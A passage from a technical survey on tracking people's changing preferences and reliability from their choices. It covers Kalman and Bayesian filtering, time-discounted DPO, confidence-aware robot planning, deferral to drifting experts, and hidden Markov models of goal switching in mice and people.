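| Mean of the last 17 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| Constant step of 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
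| Kalman filter with the correct q | 0.095 | 0.005 |

With no drift, an estimate made with the constant step is only as precise as an average of 20 readings, however many the analyst collects. The Kalman filter avoids this loss if the analyst knows q, because when q = 0 its step size keeps shrinking and its estimate becomes an ordinary average.

One way to estimate q is to compare readings that are different distances apart. The difference between two readings k steps apart has variance 2r + kq. In the example, this is 2.01 for neighbouring readings and 3 for readings 100 steps apart. Without drift, it would be 2 at any distance. A single episode contains few separate pairs that far apart, so the estimate of q will be rough. If the analyst has to guess whether there is drift, wrongly assuming it does less harm here in absolute terms than wrongly ignoring it. Forgetting old readings when there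 is no drift raises the mean squared error from 0.005 to 0.050, while ignoring real drift raises it from 0.095 to 0.67.

A surprising reading may mean that the driver's preference has changed or that the driver has become less reliable, and the analyst should respond to these in opposite ways. If q rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the analyst should trust new readings more, so the best step size nearly doubles, to 0.18. If r rises from 1 to 4 instead, the analyst should trust them less, so the best step size falls to 0.05.

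### Following choices

Analysts usually observe choices rather than numerical readings, so the Kalman formulas do not apply exactly. A Bayesian filter uses the same procedure with a logit likelihood. Before each choice, the analyst spreads out the probabilities over the possible parameter values to allow for drift. After the choice, they multiply each value's probability by the Boltzmann probability of the driver's choice under that value, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

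To track θ_t, the analyst might fix β at 1 and follow the reward gap between the safe and fast roads. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the update is approximately

new gap = old gap + P × (choice − p),

where choice is 1 for the safe road and 0 for the fast road, p is the predicted probability of the safe road, and P is the variance after the update. If the estimated gap is 1 and q is still 0.01, P settles near 0.22. Taking the safe road, which the driver was expected to do 73 per cent of the time, raises the estimate to 1.06. Taking the fast road lowers it to 0.84.

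Choices contain less information than the readings did. A choice that the driver makes the same way 73 per cent of the time gives about as much information as a reading with an error variance of 5, so the best window grows from 17 observations to about 39. A choice made the same way 95 per cent of the time gives only as much as a reading with an error variance of 21. The analyst can therefore follow a preference more closely by offering options that the person finds hard to choose between.

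The same procedure can track β_t if the analyst knows the reward gap, as with the calibration questions described earlier. Suppose the gap is 1, and the analyst thinks β is equally likely to be 2 (alert) or 0.5 (tired). A mistake lowers the probability that the driver is alert from 50 to 24 per cent, while a correct answer raises it only to 59 per cent.

After fifty correct answers, an analyst who assumed that β was fixed would be almost certain that the driver was alert. The driver would then have to make sixteen mistakes in a row before tiredness became the more likely explanation. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) avoids this by mixing the current belief with the original one before each observation:

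b_t(β) before the observation = (1 − ε) × b_{t−1}(β) after the last one + ε × b_0(β).

With ε = 0.05, three mistakes in a row are enough. The mixing keeps the analyst from becoming too certain to notice a change.

A filter that holds β at 1 will show a tired driver's preferences as weakening, because we can still infer only the product of β and θ from the driver's choices.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) studies how an observer can continually update an estimate of a machine's changing reward function. The observer watches a radar adjust its settings and revises the estimate using noisy measurements of how each adjustment affects the radar's reward.

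### Filtering and smoothing

All the estimates so far use only data up to the moment being estimated, which is called filtering. Smoothing uses data from the whole episode, so an estimate for 11 o'clock can draw on what the driver did at noon.

In the example with numerical readings, smoothing reduces the error variance in the middle of a long episode from 0.095 to 0.050. The readings before and after any moment provide two about equally precise estimates of the penalty at that moment. At the end of the episode there are no later readings, so smoothing and filtering give the same estimate. A simple form of smoothing, averaging the 35 readings centred on the moment of interest, gives an error variance of 0.058.

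Smoothing also removes the estimate's lag. If the penalty rises steadily, an estimate with a constant step of 0.095 lags about nine and a half readings behind the penalty. A centred average does not lag, because the earlier readings, which are too low, balance the later ones, which are too high.

A navigation system that has to recommend a road now can only filter. An analyst who studies the records afterwards should normally smooth, especially to find out when a change began. A developer training a chatbot on a finished labelling session can also smooth, because all the labels are available.

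### Comparisons weighted by age

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative to standard RLHF that trains a chatbot without a separate reward model. An answer's implied reward depends on how much training has raised the chatbot's probability of giving it, and DPO adjusts the chatbot until these rewards fit people's comparisons of answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that both methods assume stable preferences.

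Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added exponential forgetting to DPO. Their method, non-stationary DPO, minimises

−Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(λ log[π(a_i|x_i)/π₀(a_i|x_i)] − λ log[π(a_i′|x_i)/π₀(a_i′|x_i)]).

For comparison i, x_i is the prompt, a_i is the answer the labeller preferred, a_i′ is the rejected answer, and t_i is when the labeller chose. T is the present, π is the chatbot being trained, π₀ is the starting chatbot, and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀. DPO papers usually call this weight β, but it does not measure rationality. The only change from ordinary DPO is the factor γ^(T − t_i − 1). With γ = 0.95, a comparison's weight halves about every 13.5 time steps, so one from 50 steps ago has 8 per cent of the weight of the newest.

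Son and colleagues prove a limit on how much expected reward the trained model can lose by not knowing the current preferences exactly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss grows no faster than

d × √B × n^(−1/4),

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of comparisons and B is an upper limit on how far the true parameters move in total. The proof applies to a simplified class of models, requires B to be known, and sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so that more drift means faster forgetting. If B stays fixed, sixteen times as much data halves the bound.

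But the analysis assumes that data arrive at a roughly constant rate, so a larger n also means a longer period. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, the total change B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The result is therefore useful when the total change is limited, but it does not guarantee that an analyst can eventually estimate a preference accurately if it keeps changing.

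A synthetic test used 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the steps, changed gradually during the second and stayed fixed again in the last. The method correctly predicted over 80 per cent of final preferences for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worse. A sliding window did about as well if it covered only the last third, but it took longer to train and was more sensitive to its setting.

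Son and colleagues also trained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on three datasets with artificial drift. In one, the preferred answers to questions about world affairs moved gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted more than 60 per cent of the final preferences, and ordinary DPO about 55 per cent. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference. In the other two datasets, the researchers labelled early and late comparisons with different reward models. The discounted method's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when most preferences reversed shortly before the end.

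When preferences did not change, the discounted method matched ordinary DPO. Forgetting still loses information, as the earlier result showed, but the loss may not show in a large dataset. With 100 time steps and γ = 0.95, the weighted data are worth about 39 steps of equally weighted data, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons is worth nearly 4,000. An analyst with 100 comparisons from one labeller would be left with the equivalent of about 39, and the estimate would suffer.

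These tests show that the method can recover from drift that researchers put into a dataset, but not that real labellers drift this way. For one dataset, the researchers used the true time of the change to choose γ, which would not be possible with real data. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) cites the exponential discount as the approach to drift over time, and says that most later variants of DPO have changed the training objective to address other weaknesses.

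Age weighting can be harmful if the labeller's reliability changes. Suppose a labeller's preferences stay the same but fatigue lowers β from 2 to 0.5 during a session. For a reward gap of 1, an early answer contains about seven times as much information about that gap as a late one, but age weighting would count the late answers most. The analyst would do better to estimate β_t and include it in the likelihood, which reduces the influence of answers given while tired. Discounting by age makes more sense across months or years, when public opinion or a developer's guidelines may have changed, than within an afternoon. Son and colleagues suggest that their method could also estimate preferences at an earlier moment by discounting comparisons from both before and after it, a form of smoothing, but they leave this to future work.

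### Robots that become cautious when predictions fail

A robot moving among people has only seconds to detect that its predictions are wrong. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a small drone do this by re-estimating β while it flew around a walking person. Its predictions assume that the person is heading straight for a known goal. The drone predicts the person's next step with the Boltzmann model, scoring each step by the distance walked plus the distance remaining to the goal.

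Suppose the person is three metres from the goal and can step one metre forward, left or right. A forward step scores −3 and a sideways step scores −4.16. With β = 5, the drone would assign a probability of 99.4 per cent to a forward step and 0.3 per cent to a step left. With β = 0.5, those figures would be 47 and 26 per cent. If the person does step left, perhaps to avoid spilled coffee that the drone cannot detect, that one observation multiplies the odds of the lower β against the higher one by about 89.

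With a lower β, the drone's predictions cover more of the room. The planner looks for a route with less than a 1 per cent estimated chance of collision, so the drone keeps farther from the person or waits. When the person starts walking predictably again, β rises and the drone can return to a more direct route. Fisac and colleagues track only about ten values of β to keep the calculation fast enough, and report that this works much better than a fixed value. Between observations, they make the probabilities of these values slightly more equal, which reduces the influence of old behaviour.

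β also falls when the person sensibly walks around a spill, so Fisac and colleagues call it "model confidence". To avoid collisions, the drone only needs to detect that its predictions are failing, whatever the reason.

The drone can also be too cautious if the person has chosen a different goal, keeping its distance long after their new path has become predictable. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) addresses this by updating probabilities for both β and the person's goal, and allowing both to change over time. A new destination can then explain a turn, provided that it is on the method's list of possible goals. Considering every combination of goal and β takes more computation, so the method approximates the predictions by sampling, which graphics processors can do in parallel.

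*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) uses exponential forgetting to estimate how a person behaves while sharing control of a machine with a robot. Before the task, the method computes several models of how the person might act, each assuming a different depth of strategic reasoning. During the task, it measures how badly each model predicts the machine's movements, giving older errors less weight, and the robot responds to the person's expected action. The paper tests this only in simulation.

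### Predicting when an expert will be reliable

Some systems use an estimate of a person's current skill to decide whether to ask that person for help. In learning to defer, a classifier either answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the expert's accuracy changes, the right decision for the same question may change too.

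Mou and colleagues compared a standard system, which assumes the expert's accuracy is fixed, with two that allow it to drift. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It also receives feedback on whether the expert's most recent known answer was right, which is available only for images that the system deferred to the expert.

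Mou and colleagues tested the systems on photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real online workers. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier and expert together got right.

| System | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fixed expert | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
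| Feedback only every 10 steps | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| No feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Allowing for drift improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Almost all of this gain came from knowing when in the session the expert usually did badly, because the simulated expert followed the same accuracy curve in training and testing. Removing all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. For worker 454, feedback added 0.36 points when it arrived immediately and 0.15 when it arrived every ten steps. It added 0.25 points when only a quarter of the results were available, and 0.27 when 30 per cent of them were wrong.

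Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern. When Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five steps, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers. But the network's overall advantage over the fixed system shrank, because it still relied partly on the expert's usual accuracy. When they extended the session beyond the 50 steps used in training, the network sometimes did worse than the fixed system, by as much as 1.6 points. A system that has stopped deferring also gets no new results, so it cannot detect when the expert recovers.

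Mou and colleagues also replaced the simulated answers with the three workers' real ones. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. This shows that the method can work when a real worker finds some images harder than others. But they had built the training curves from the same 200 answers per worker that they used in this test, so the network's training already reflected roughly when each worker's accuracy would fall. A lapse like the one worker 1004 had halfway through the session would probably come at a different time on another day.

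Mou and colleagues ran a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the working week. Allowing for drift improved how well the system separated scans with and without each finding, from 0.792 to about 0.836 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had amplified the drift because, when scaled to the accuracy range of real radiologists, it was too small to affect which cases the system should defer, and they describe the result as a stress test. Tracking helps with deferral only if the expert is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the classifier on the same kind of case. For example, an expert whose accuracy drifts from 95 to 90 per cent should still get every case on which the classifier is only 80 per cent sure.

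### A separate β for each comparison

Reliability can also differ from one comparison to the next without following any trend. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β according to how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the labeller's choice. A language model acting as a judge looks at the question and the chosen answer and estimates this probability, b_i. The method then sets

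β_i = σ(k(b₀ − b_i)),

where b₀ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and b₀ = 0.5, an estimated probability of bias of 0.1 gives β = 0.98, and a probability of 0.9 gives β = 0.02.

The method can therefore learn the unbiased answer even when most labels favour the biased one. Suppose three labellers choose a biased answer and one chooses an unbiased one. At the start of training, when the two answers have equal rewards, each label's influence is proportional to its β. The three labels for the biased answer have a combined weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.98 for the other label.

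Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. They labelled the biased answer as the preferred one in three out of four training comparisons. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the correct answer 1.8 per cent of the time. A model trained with a separate β for each comparison did so 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for the model before this training. Other fixed values of β and random values did no better than a fixed value of 1.

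The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The gain over the fixed-β model was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but at most 1 point for the four types on which its accuracy was below 55 per cent. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they were systematically wrong.

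Discounting some labels is reasonable here because these questions have correct answers. When a label expresses a real preference, the judge may discount it only because they disagree with what the labeller values. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

β_i is also better understood as a weight on the evidence than as an estimate of the labeller's reliability, because it depends on which answer the labeller chose. Suppose the unbiased answer is worth 1 more than the biased one. With the values above, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the labeller chooses the unbiased answer and 0.50 that they choose the biased one. These add up to 1.23, so they cannot both be right. A consistent model of the labeller would have to set β before seeing the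 choice, perhaps from the difficulty of the question or the time already spent labelling. The judge also ignores the time, so a tired labeller who made careless mistakes would keep a high β unless those mistakes happened to look like a known bias.

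## What if a person switches between goals or states of attention?

The tracking methods assume that a preference changes gradually. But a driver may be careful all morning, get a call saying that the shop closes early, and hurry from the next trip onwards. A tracker would need several trips to adjust, and until then its estimates would fall between the two preferences and match neither. Another approach is to assume that the driver has a few distinct modes, each with its own θ or β, and to infer which mode the driver was in on each trip.

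### Modes that the analyst cannot see

A hidden Markov model represents this switching with K modes. Each mode k has its own reward r_k, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule using the current mode's reward. Between choices, the person moves from mode j to mode k with probability Λ_jk. The modes are hidden because the analyst observes only the choices. "Markov" means that the chance of moving depends on the current mode but not on earlier ones.

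The analyst knows neither the mode behind each choice nor the reward for each mode, but could estimate either from the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between two steps. It uses the current rewards to calculate which mode best explains each choice, then sorts the choices into K piles by mode and infers a new reward from each pile.

The analyst begins by calculating the probability that the person was in mode k at choice t, given every choice in the episode:

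w_t(k) = F_t(k) B_t(k) / Σ_j F_t(j) B_t(j).

F_t(k) is the probability of making the choices up to t and being in mode k at t. B_t(k) is the probability of the later choices if the person is in mode k at t. The analyst computes F from the start of the episode forwards and B from the end backwards:

F_t(k) = P(c_t | r_k) Σ_j F_{t−1}(j) Λ_jk

B_t(k) = Σ_j Λ_kj P(c_{t+1} | r_j) B_{t+1}(j).

The analyst then refits each mode's reward to all the choices, weighting each choice by w_t(k), so that the new r_k maximises Σ_t w_t(k) log P(c_t | r_k). The new Λ_jk is the expected number of moves from j to k divided by the expected number of times the person was in j and made another choice afterwards. The analyst repeats both steps until the estimates settle. No round can make the observed choices less probable, but the estimates can settle on values that are better than nearby ones without being the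 best overall, so analysts usually run the procedure from several starting points.

Suppose the driver makes eight trips. The analyst guesses that a careful driver takes the safe road 73 per cent of the time and a hurried one 27 per cent, that the driver is equally likely to start in either mode, and that the chance of switching between trips is 10 per cent. The inference step then gives these probabilities:

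| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road taken | Safe | Safe | Fast | Safe | Safe | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Probability of careful mode | 81% | 79% | 67% | 69% | 59% | 29% | 19% | 18% |

The driver took the fast road on both the third and sixth trips, but the analyst interprets them differently. The third trip comes between safe ones, so it looks like a careful driver's lapse, while the sixth begins a run of fast trips. An analyst who stopped after the sixth trip would still put the probability that the driver was in the careful mode on that trip at 59 per cent. The next two trips, also fast, lower that estimate to 29 per cent, just as later data revise earlier estimates in the smoothing methods described above.

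In the refitting step, the careful mode accounts for about 4.2 trips, 2.9 of them on the safe road, so its reward gap in favour of the safe road falls from 1 to 0.78. The hurried mode's gap moves from −1 to −0.87. The estimated chance of leaving the careful mode rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and the chance of returning to it falls from 10 to about 6 per cent. A pooled estimate from the same eight trips would put the gap at zero.

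Campbell and colleagues' survey model also allowed people's preferences to change between phases, but everyone entered each phase at the same question. A hidden Markov model lets each person switch at a different time and switch back.

### What makes the mode change

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, used this design to study animals. They compared it with dynamic IRL, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow published in 2022. Dynamic IRL gives each place in the environment a reward

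r_t(s) = Σ_k g_t(k) m_k(s),

where each map m_k scores the places by one goal, such as reaching water, and the weights g_t(k) follow a random walk. It therefore tracks a gradually changing mixture. An animal can be mostly after water and slightly drawn towards home, and it moves between the two goals smoothly.

Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that headed for one corner of a 5 × 5 grid but sometimes gave up and returned to its starting point. It had a 30 per cent chance of switching goals each time it hit a barrier. Their hidden Markov method predicted the moves of both this agent and real mice in a maze better than dynamic IRL did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that goals change in steps. But their method predicted the simulated agent better even with only one mode, so part of its advantage came from how it infers a reward. The grid results also can't show how animals switch, because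 the agent was programmed to switch abruptly.

If switches between goals follow an ordinary Markov chain, a mouse is as likely to lose interest in water on its way to a drink as it is just after one. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, address this with SWIRL, a method in which the animal's next goal depends on its location as well as its current goal. SWIRL also lets the reward depend on where the animal was one step earlier. They tested it on a simulated agent that alternated between home and a water port that gave water only once per visit. Only the version with both additions recovered the true rewards accurately. Making switches depend on location helped most in detecting when the agent had changed goals.

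SWIRL becomes expensive with a longer memory. A maze with 127 locations has 127² = 16,129 pairs of successive locations, and over two million triples. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the transition probabilities with a small recurrent neural network. Their method, PRISM, reads the record one step at a time and gives each mode a weight f_t(k) based on everything so far. The inference step becomes

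w_t(k) = f_t(k) P(a_t | s_t, r_k) / Σ_j f_t(j) P(a_t | s_t, r_j),

with no backward pass, because the formula treats the modes at different steps as independent once the record is known. The refitting step still infers a separate reward for each mode from the weighted actions.

| Method | Reward at each moment | What the next mode depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | A mixture of maps | No separate modes: the weights drift |
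| Multi-intention inverse Q-learning | One of K rewards | The current mode |
| SWIRL | One of K rewards, with a short memory | The current mode and location |
| PRISM | One of K rewards | The recorded history |

### Mice in a maze

Researchers have tested all four designs on the same recordings of ten thirsty mice, which moved freely around a dark maze of 127 junctions and dead ends for seven hours. One dead end had a water port, which gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 moves, with no labels for what the mice were doing.

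Among models with two to five modes, the one with three fitted best. In one mode the mice headed for the water port, in another they returned to the entrance, and in the third they explored the rest of the maze. The inferred rewards also reflected the 90-second limit. In the explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the full method, visits to the port usually came near the end of a water-mode stretch. Simpler versions switched rapidly between modes and sometimes labelled a stretch as water-seeking when the mouse never reached the port.

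Sheng and colleagues recovered similar water, home and explore modes with PRISM. On stretches not used for training, PRISM scored −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. The score is the average logarithm of the probability a method gave to the mouse's actual move, so these scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 52 and 48 per cent. PRISM with a single mode scored −0.87, or about 42 per cent. But Ke and colleagues had already found that SWIRL fits better with a memory of three or four locations than with the two used in this comparison, so SWIRL can score higher than −0.73.

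The comparison may overstate PRISM's performance for another reason. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the move made at that step. Unless the researchers left it out during scoring, the network could use the move to choose the mode that best predicts it. Suppose the van driver chooses roads by tossing a coin. A forecast made before the toss gives each choice a probability of 50 per cent and scores −0.69. An analyst who sees the choice first, then picks the careful or hurried mode to match, would give every choice a probability of 73 per cent and score −0.31, although the driver has no modes. Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes of mode in the maze, which would limit this effect but not eliminate it.

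### Better prediction and real motives

Even a fair improvement in prediction would not show that a method had found an animal's motives. Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose rewards they knew. The agent became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier, and PRISM predicted its moves better than the other methods did. PRISM recovered the reward behind giving up more accurately than a method with one fixed reward (an error of 5.60 against 6.74, where zero is perfect), but it recovered the reward behind pursuing the goal less accurately (2.40 against 2.06).

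All these methods effectively fix β at 1 within each mode, so they can only represent inattentive wandering as a reward for going to many different places. In Sheng and colleagues' results, the explore mode has no dominant target, and the model's predictions of which way a mouse will turn are less certain. Curiosity could explain this, but a period of low β would look much the same.

The water mode has a different problem, because nobody measured how thirsty the mice were. An analyst who included thirst in the state, as in the earlier kiosk example, could explain some of the switches with one unchanging reward. Ke and colleagues use location partly as a stand-in for thirst, since a mouse far from the port has probably been away for a while. The record of port visits provides a more direct measure, the time since the mouse's last drink. A mouse may also leave the port while still thirsty because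 it has learned that no more water is coming. In that case its belief about the port has changed, but its preferences and bodily state need not have changed.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving a mouse plenty of water before it enters the maze. A model with thirst in the state would predict fewer early visits to the port, while a hidden Markov model fitted to thirsty mice would still predict the usual number. Researchers could also change the delay at the port without changing how much the mice had drunk.

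Brain recordings provide another outside check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared them with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in signalling reward. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine. This is some evidence that the inferred rewards reflect something inside the animal, but the comparison does not test whether the animal's goals switch.

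Some of the researchers behind SWIRL have since proposed a model without sharp switches. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) models behaviour as a changing combination of reusable patterns, several of which can be active at once. A mouse grooming its side, for example, might combine a grooming pattern with a turning one. Wang and colleagues argue that assigning one label to each moment creates artificial boundaries. Assigning one goal to each moment could do the same. A driver who wants to be home by six but dislikes dangerous junctions has both motives all day, and a model with two modes might show switches when only the balance between those motives has changed.

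### Switches in attention

Reliability can switch in the same way while the reward stays fixed, with β high when the person is engaged and low when they are disengaged. EM then gives answers from disengaged periods less weight when it estimates the reward.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, studied mice and people who had to judge what they saw. Their model, called a GLM-HMM, gives each mode its own set of weights:

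P(right) = σ(a_k × stimulus + b_k + other terms).

Here a_k is how strongly the stimulus influences choices in mode k, b_k is a bias towards one side, and the other terms include the previous choice. The mice had one engaged mode, in which they relied heavily on the stimulus, and several biased modes, in which they made many errors. A mode typically lasted tens to hundreds of choices, and the mice often switched several times in a session.

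Researchers had usually treated mistakes on easy questions as lapses that are equally likely at any time. If attention switches instead, mistakes tend to cluster, even when the total number is the same. Suppose a labeller gets 10 per cent of easy questions wrong. If the errors are independent, two neighbouring answers will both be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. If the labeller instead spends a fifth of the session in long disengaged spells, guessing between two options, and makes no other mistakes, both answers will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. An analyst can therefore look for attention switches by checking whether errors on questions with known answers come in runs.

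A biased mode differs from random choice because a mouse that turns right whatever it sees is highly predictable. With only a single β in the model, this habit can look like reliability, as happened with the Danish travellers, so the model needs a separate term for it.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, use a simpler pair of modes in learning and decision tasks. The person either follows the task model or chooses at random. If q_t is the probability of being engaged, based on earlier choices, the probability of the next choice is

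P(c_t) = q_t × P(c_t | engaged) + (1 − q_t) / n,

where n is the number of options. The standard method uses one constant q for the whole task. In simulations, letting it vary improved both the fit and the parameter estimates, especially when people stayed inattentive for long periods. Li and colleagues also found benefits in four published datasets covering different tasks and groups.

For example, suppose a labeller with a true reward gap of 2 pays attention to 80 per cent of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. The labeller picks the better answer 80 per cent of the time, so a model without lapses estimates the gap as 1.4. A constant lapse rate of the right size would correct this estimate, but it would treat every choice as equally likely to be a guess. A switching model can give more weight to choices from stretches when the labeller was probably paying attention.

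Worker 1004's lapse in Mou and colleagues' photograph data fits well with a switch in attention. Random answers among ten categories would be right 10 per cent of the time, close to this worker's 15 per cent, so the worker may have stopped looking at the photographs. But such lapses were rare, so a model that allows for switching would not help much with most workers.

### How far the results carry over to people

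The maze mice had been deprived of water, so they had an obvious reason to change goals once they drank. A labeller comparing chatbot answers has no comparable drive that builds up and then disappears within minutes. The maze study also recorded 119,000 moves, far more than the comparisons in a labelling session. The animal results show that switching models can find sensible structure in long records of behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how often people's preferences switch.

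Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four modes, the method separated approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These modes are recognisable subgoals of one fixed preference, not changes in what the operator wanted. A person whose only goal is to put a cup on a shelf has to approach the cup, grip it and carry it in that order. An assistant that treated the modes as changes of preference might wrongly conclude, as the person reached for the cup, that they no longer wanted to put it on the shelf.

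Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, asked people directly about driving. They reasoned that a driver might slow down politely when another car cuts in, become annoyed, and block the next car that tries it. If an analyst asks about the two situations separately, these answers look inconsistent and suggest a low β. So the researchers showed each person a short video to set the scene, asked them to choose between two continuations, and then offered two continuations of the one they had chosen. The second answer could reveal how the first scene had affected the person.

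Each mode in their model has its own driving preferences. The probability of moving from mode i to mode j is proportional to

G_ij exp(u_j · φ(x)),

where G_ij is the general tendency to make that move, φ(x) describes the scene x that the person has just watched, and u_j says which features of a scene lead to mode j. An algorithm chooses the questions whose answers it expects to rule out the most combinations of preferences and transitions. In simulation, the method recovered both modes and the transitions between them, though it learned the transitions slowly. The simulations ran for between 600 and 2,000 sequences of questions.

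With ten real people, Basu and colleagues found hardly any difference between the modes. Each person's average reward differed between the two modes by only 6 to 12 per cent. The participants preferred routes based on the learned preferences to altered versions, but the mode they were supposed to be in did not significantly affect which mode's route they rated higher. This is mild evidence that their preferences were stable. But Basu and colleagues point out that legal driving leaves little room for two very different sets of preferences, that more questions might have distinguished the two sets, and that a simulator may not make anyone angry.

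### Rankings and the order of answers

If a person switches between modes, comparisons between two options may not show it at all. Suppose the van driver can take a fast, dangerous road, a slow, safe one, or one in between. In the hurried mode the driver ranks them from fastest to slowest, and in the careful mode from slowest to fastest. If the driver is in each mode half the time, every pair of roads splits 50–50, as it would if the driver chose at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the two-mode driver gives only two of the six possible orders and never puts the middle road first, while a driver ranking at random gives all six equally often.

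*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses rankings because, according to a theoretical result it cites, pairwise comparisons cannot always separate a mixture of preferences. That result treats each comparison as a separate draw from the mixture. When a person stays in one mode for several questions, the order of the answers provides more information. A driver who gives ten hurried answers in a row and then ten careful ones is clearly not choosing at random, even if all the questions are pairwise. The questions can still be shuffled, but the analyst needs a record of when the person answered each one.

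### Choosing the number of modes

Adding modes to a model never worsens its best fit to the data used to fit it. In the eight trips above, a driver with no preference between the roads would produce the observed choices with probability 0.0039. If the driver starts out careful and later becomes hurried for good, the best-fitting version raises this to 0.0083. For a driver who never makes a mistake and switches modes three times to match the road taken, the probability is 0.0093. Eight choices cannot rule out this last account, which treats every lapse as a change of goal. A preference for few switches would favour the single-switch account, but the analyst has to supply that preference.

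Testing on new data is a better guide to the number of modes than fit alone, but it does not always settle the choice. PRISM's score in the maze rose from −0.65 with three modes to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the maze had two obvious goals, with exploration as the third mode, and because the gains were smaller beyond three. On the robot-arm data, the score rose from −1.81 with two modes to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. Beyond four modes, the extra ones captured brief gripper movements that the researchers could not easily name. Some of these gains could also come from the fact that the network receives the current action as input, since more modes give it more ways to match each move.

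Zhu and colleagues prefer to let researchers set the number of modes according to the level of detail they need. Methods that infer the number automatically can create redundant modes and jump rapidly between them, unless the model also makes staying in the same mode more likely. The number therefore depends partly on what the analyst wants to describe. A driver's day might have two modes if the analyst cares about speed and safety, and five if lunch, phone calls and bad weather matter too.

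The labels also have no fixed meaning. Swapping "careful" and "hurried" throughout the model, including the transition probabilities, leaves every prediction unchanged. Three modes can be labelled in six equivalent ways, and six modes in 720. If an analyst averages over many possible solutions, mode 1 may be careful in half of them and hurried in the rest, so the average describes neither. Basu and colleagues avoid this by ordering the modes by one of their weights. Similarly, EM never separates two modes that start with exactly the same reward and transition probabilities, because every choice counts equally towards each.

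Short episodes make all of this harder. If the van driver has a 10 per cent chance of switching between trips, a day of twenty trips contains about two switches, so the estimated switching rate will be very rough. An analyst following the driver live will also often see switches that have not happened. With the modes used above, two fast trips in a row after a long run of safe ones are enough to make the hurried mode look more likely than the careful one, yet a careful driver will take the fast road on both trips of any given pair about 7 per cent of the time. Combining records from many people gives a better estimate of how often switches occur, provided that they share the same modes, but it does not show when a particular driver switched.

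## What can be inferred from a person who is still learning?

A driver who switches to a different road at midday may want the same things as in the morning but know the roads better. In that case the driver's preferences, θ, have stayed fixed while the behaviour changed, and the change is evidence about θ. People tend to repeat what turned out well and drop what turned out badly, so an analyst who sees how a trip went and what the driver did next learns something about what the driver counts as a good trip.

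### Apples and bananas

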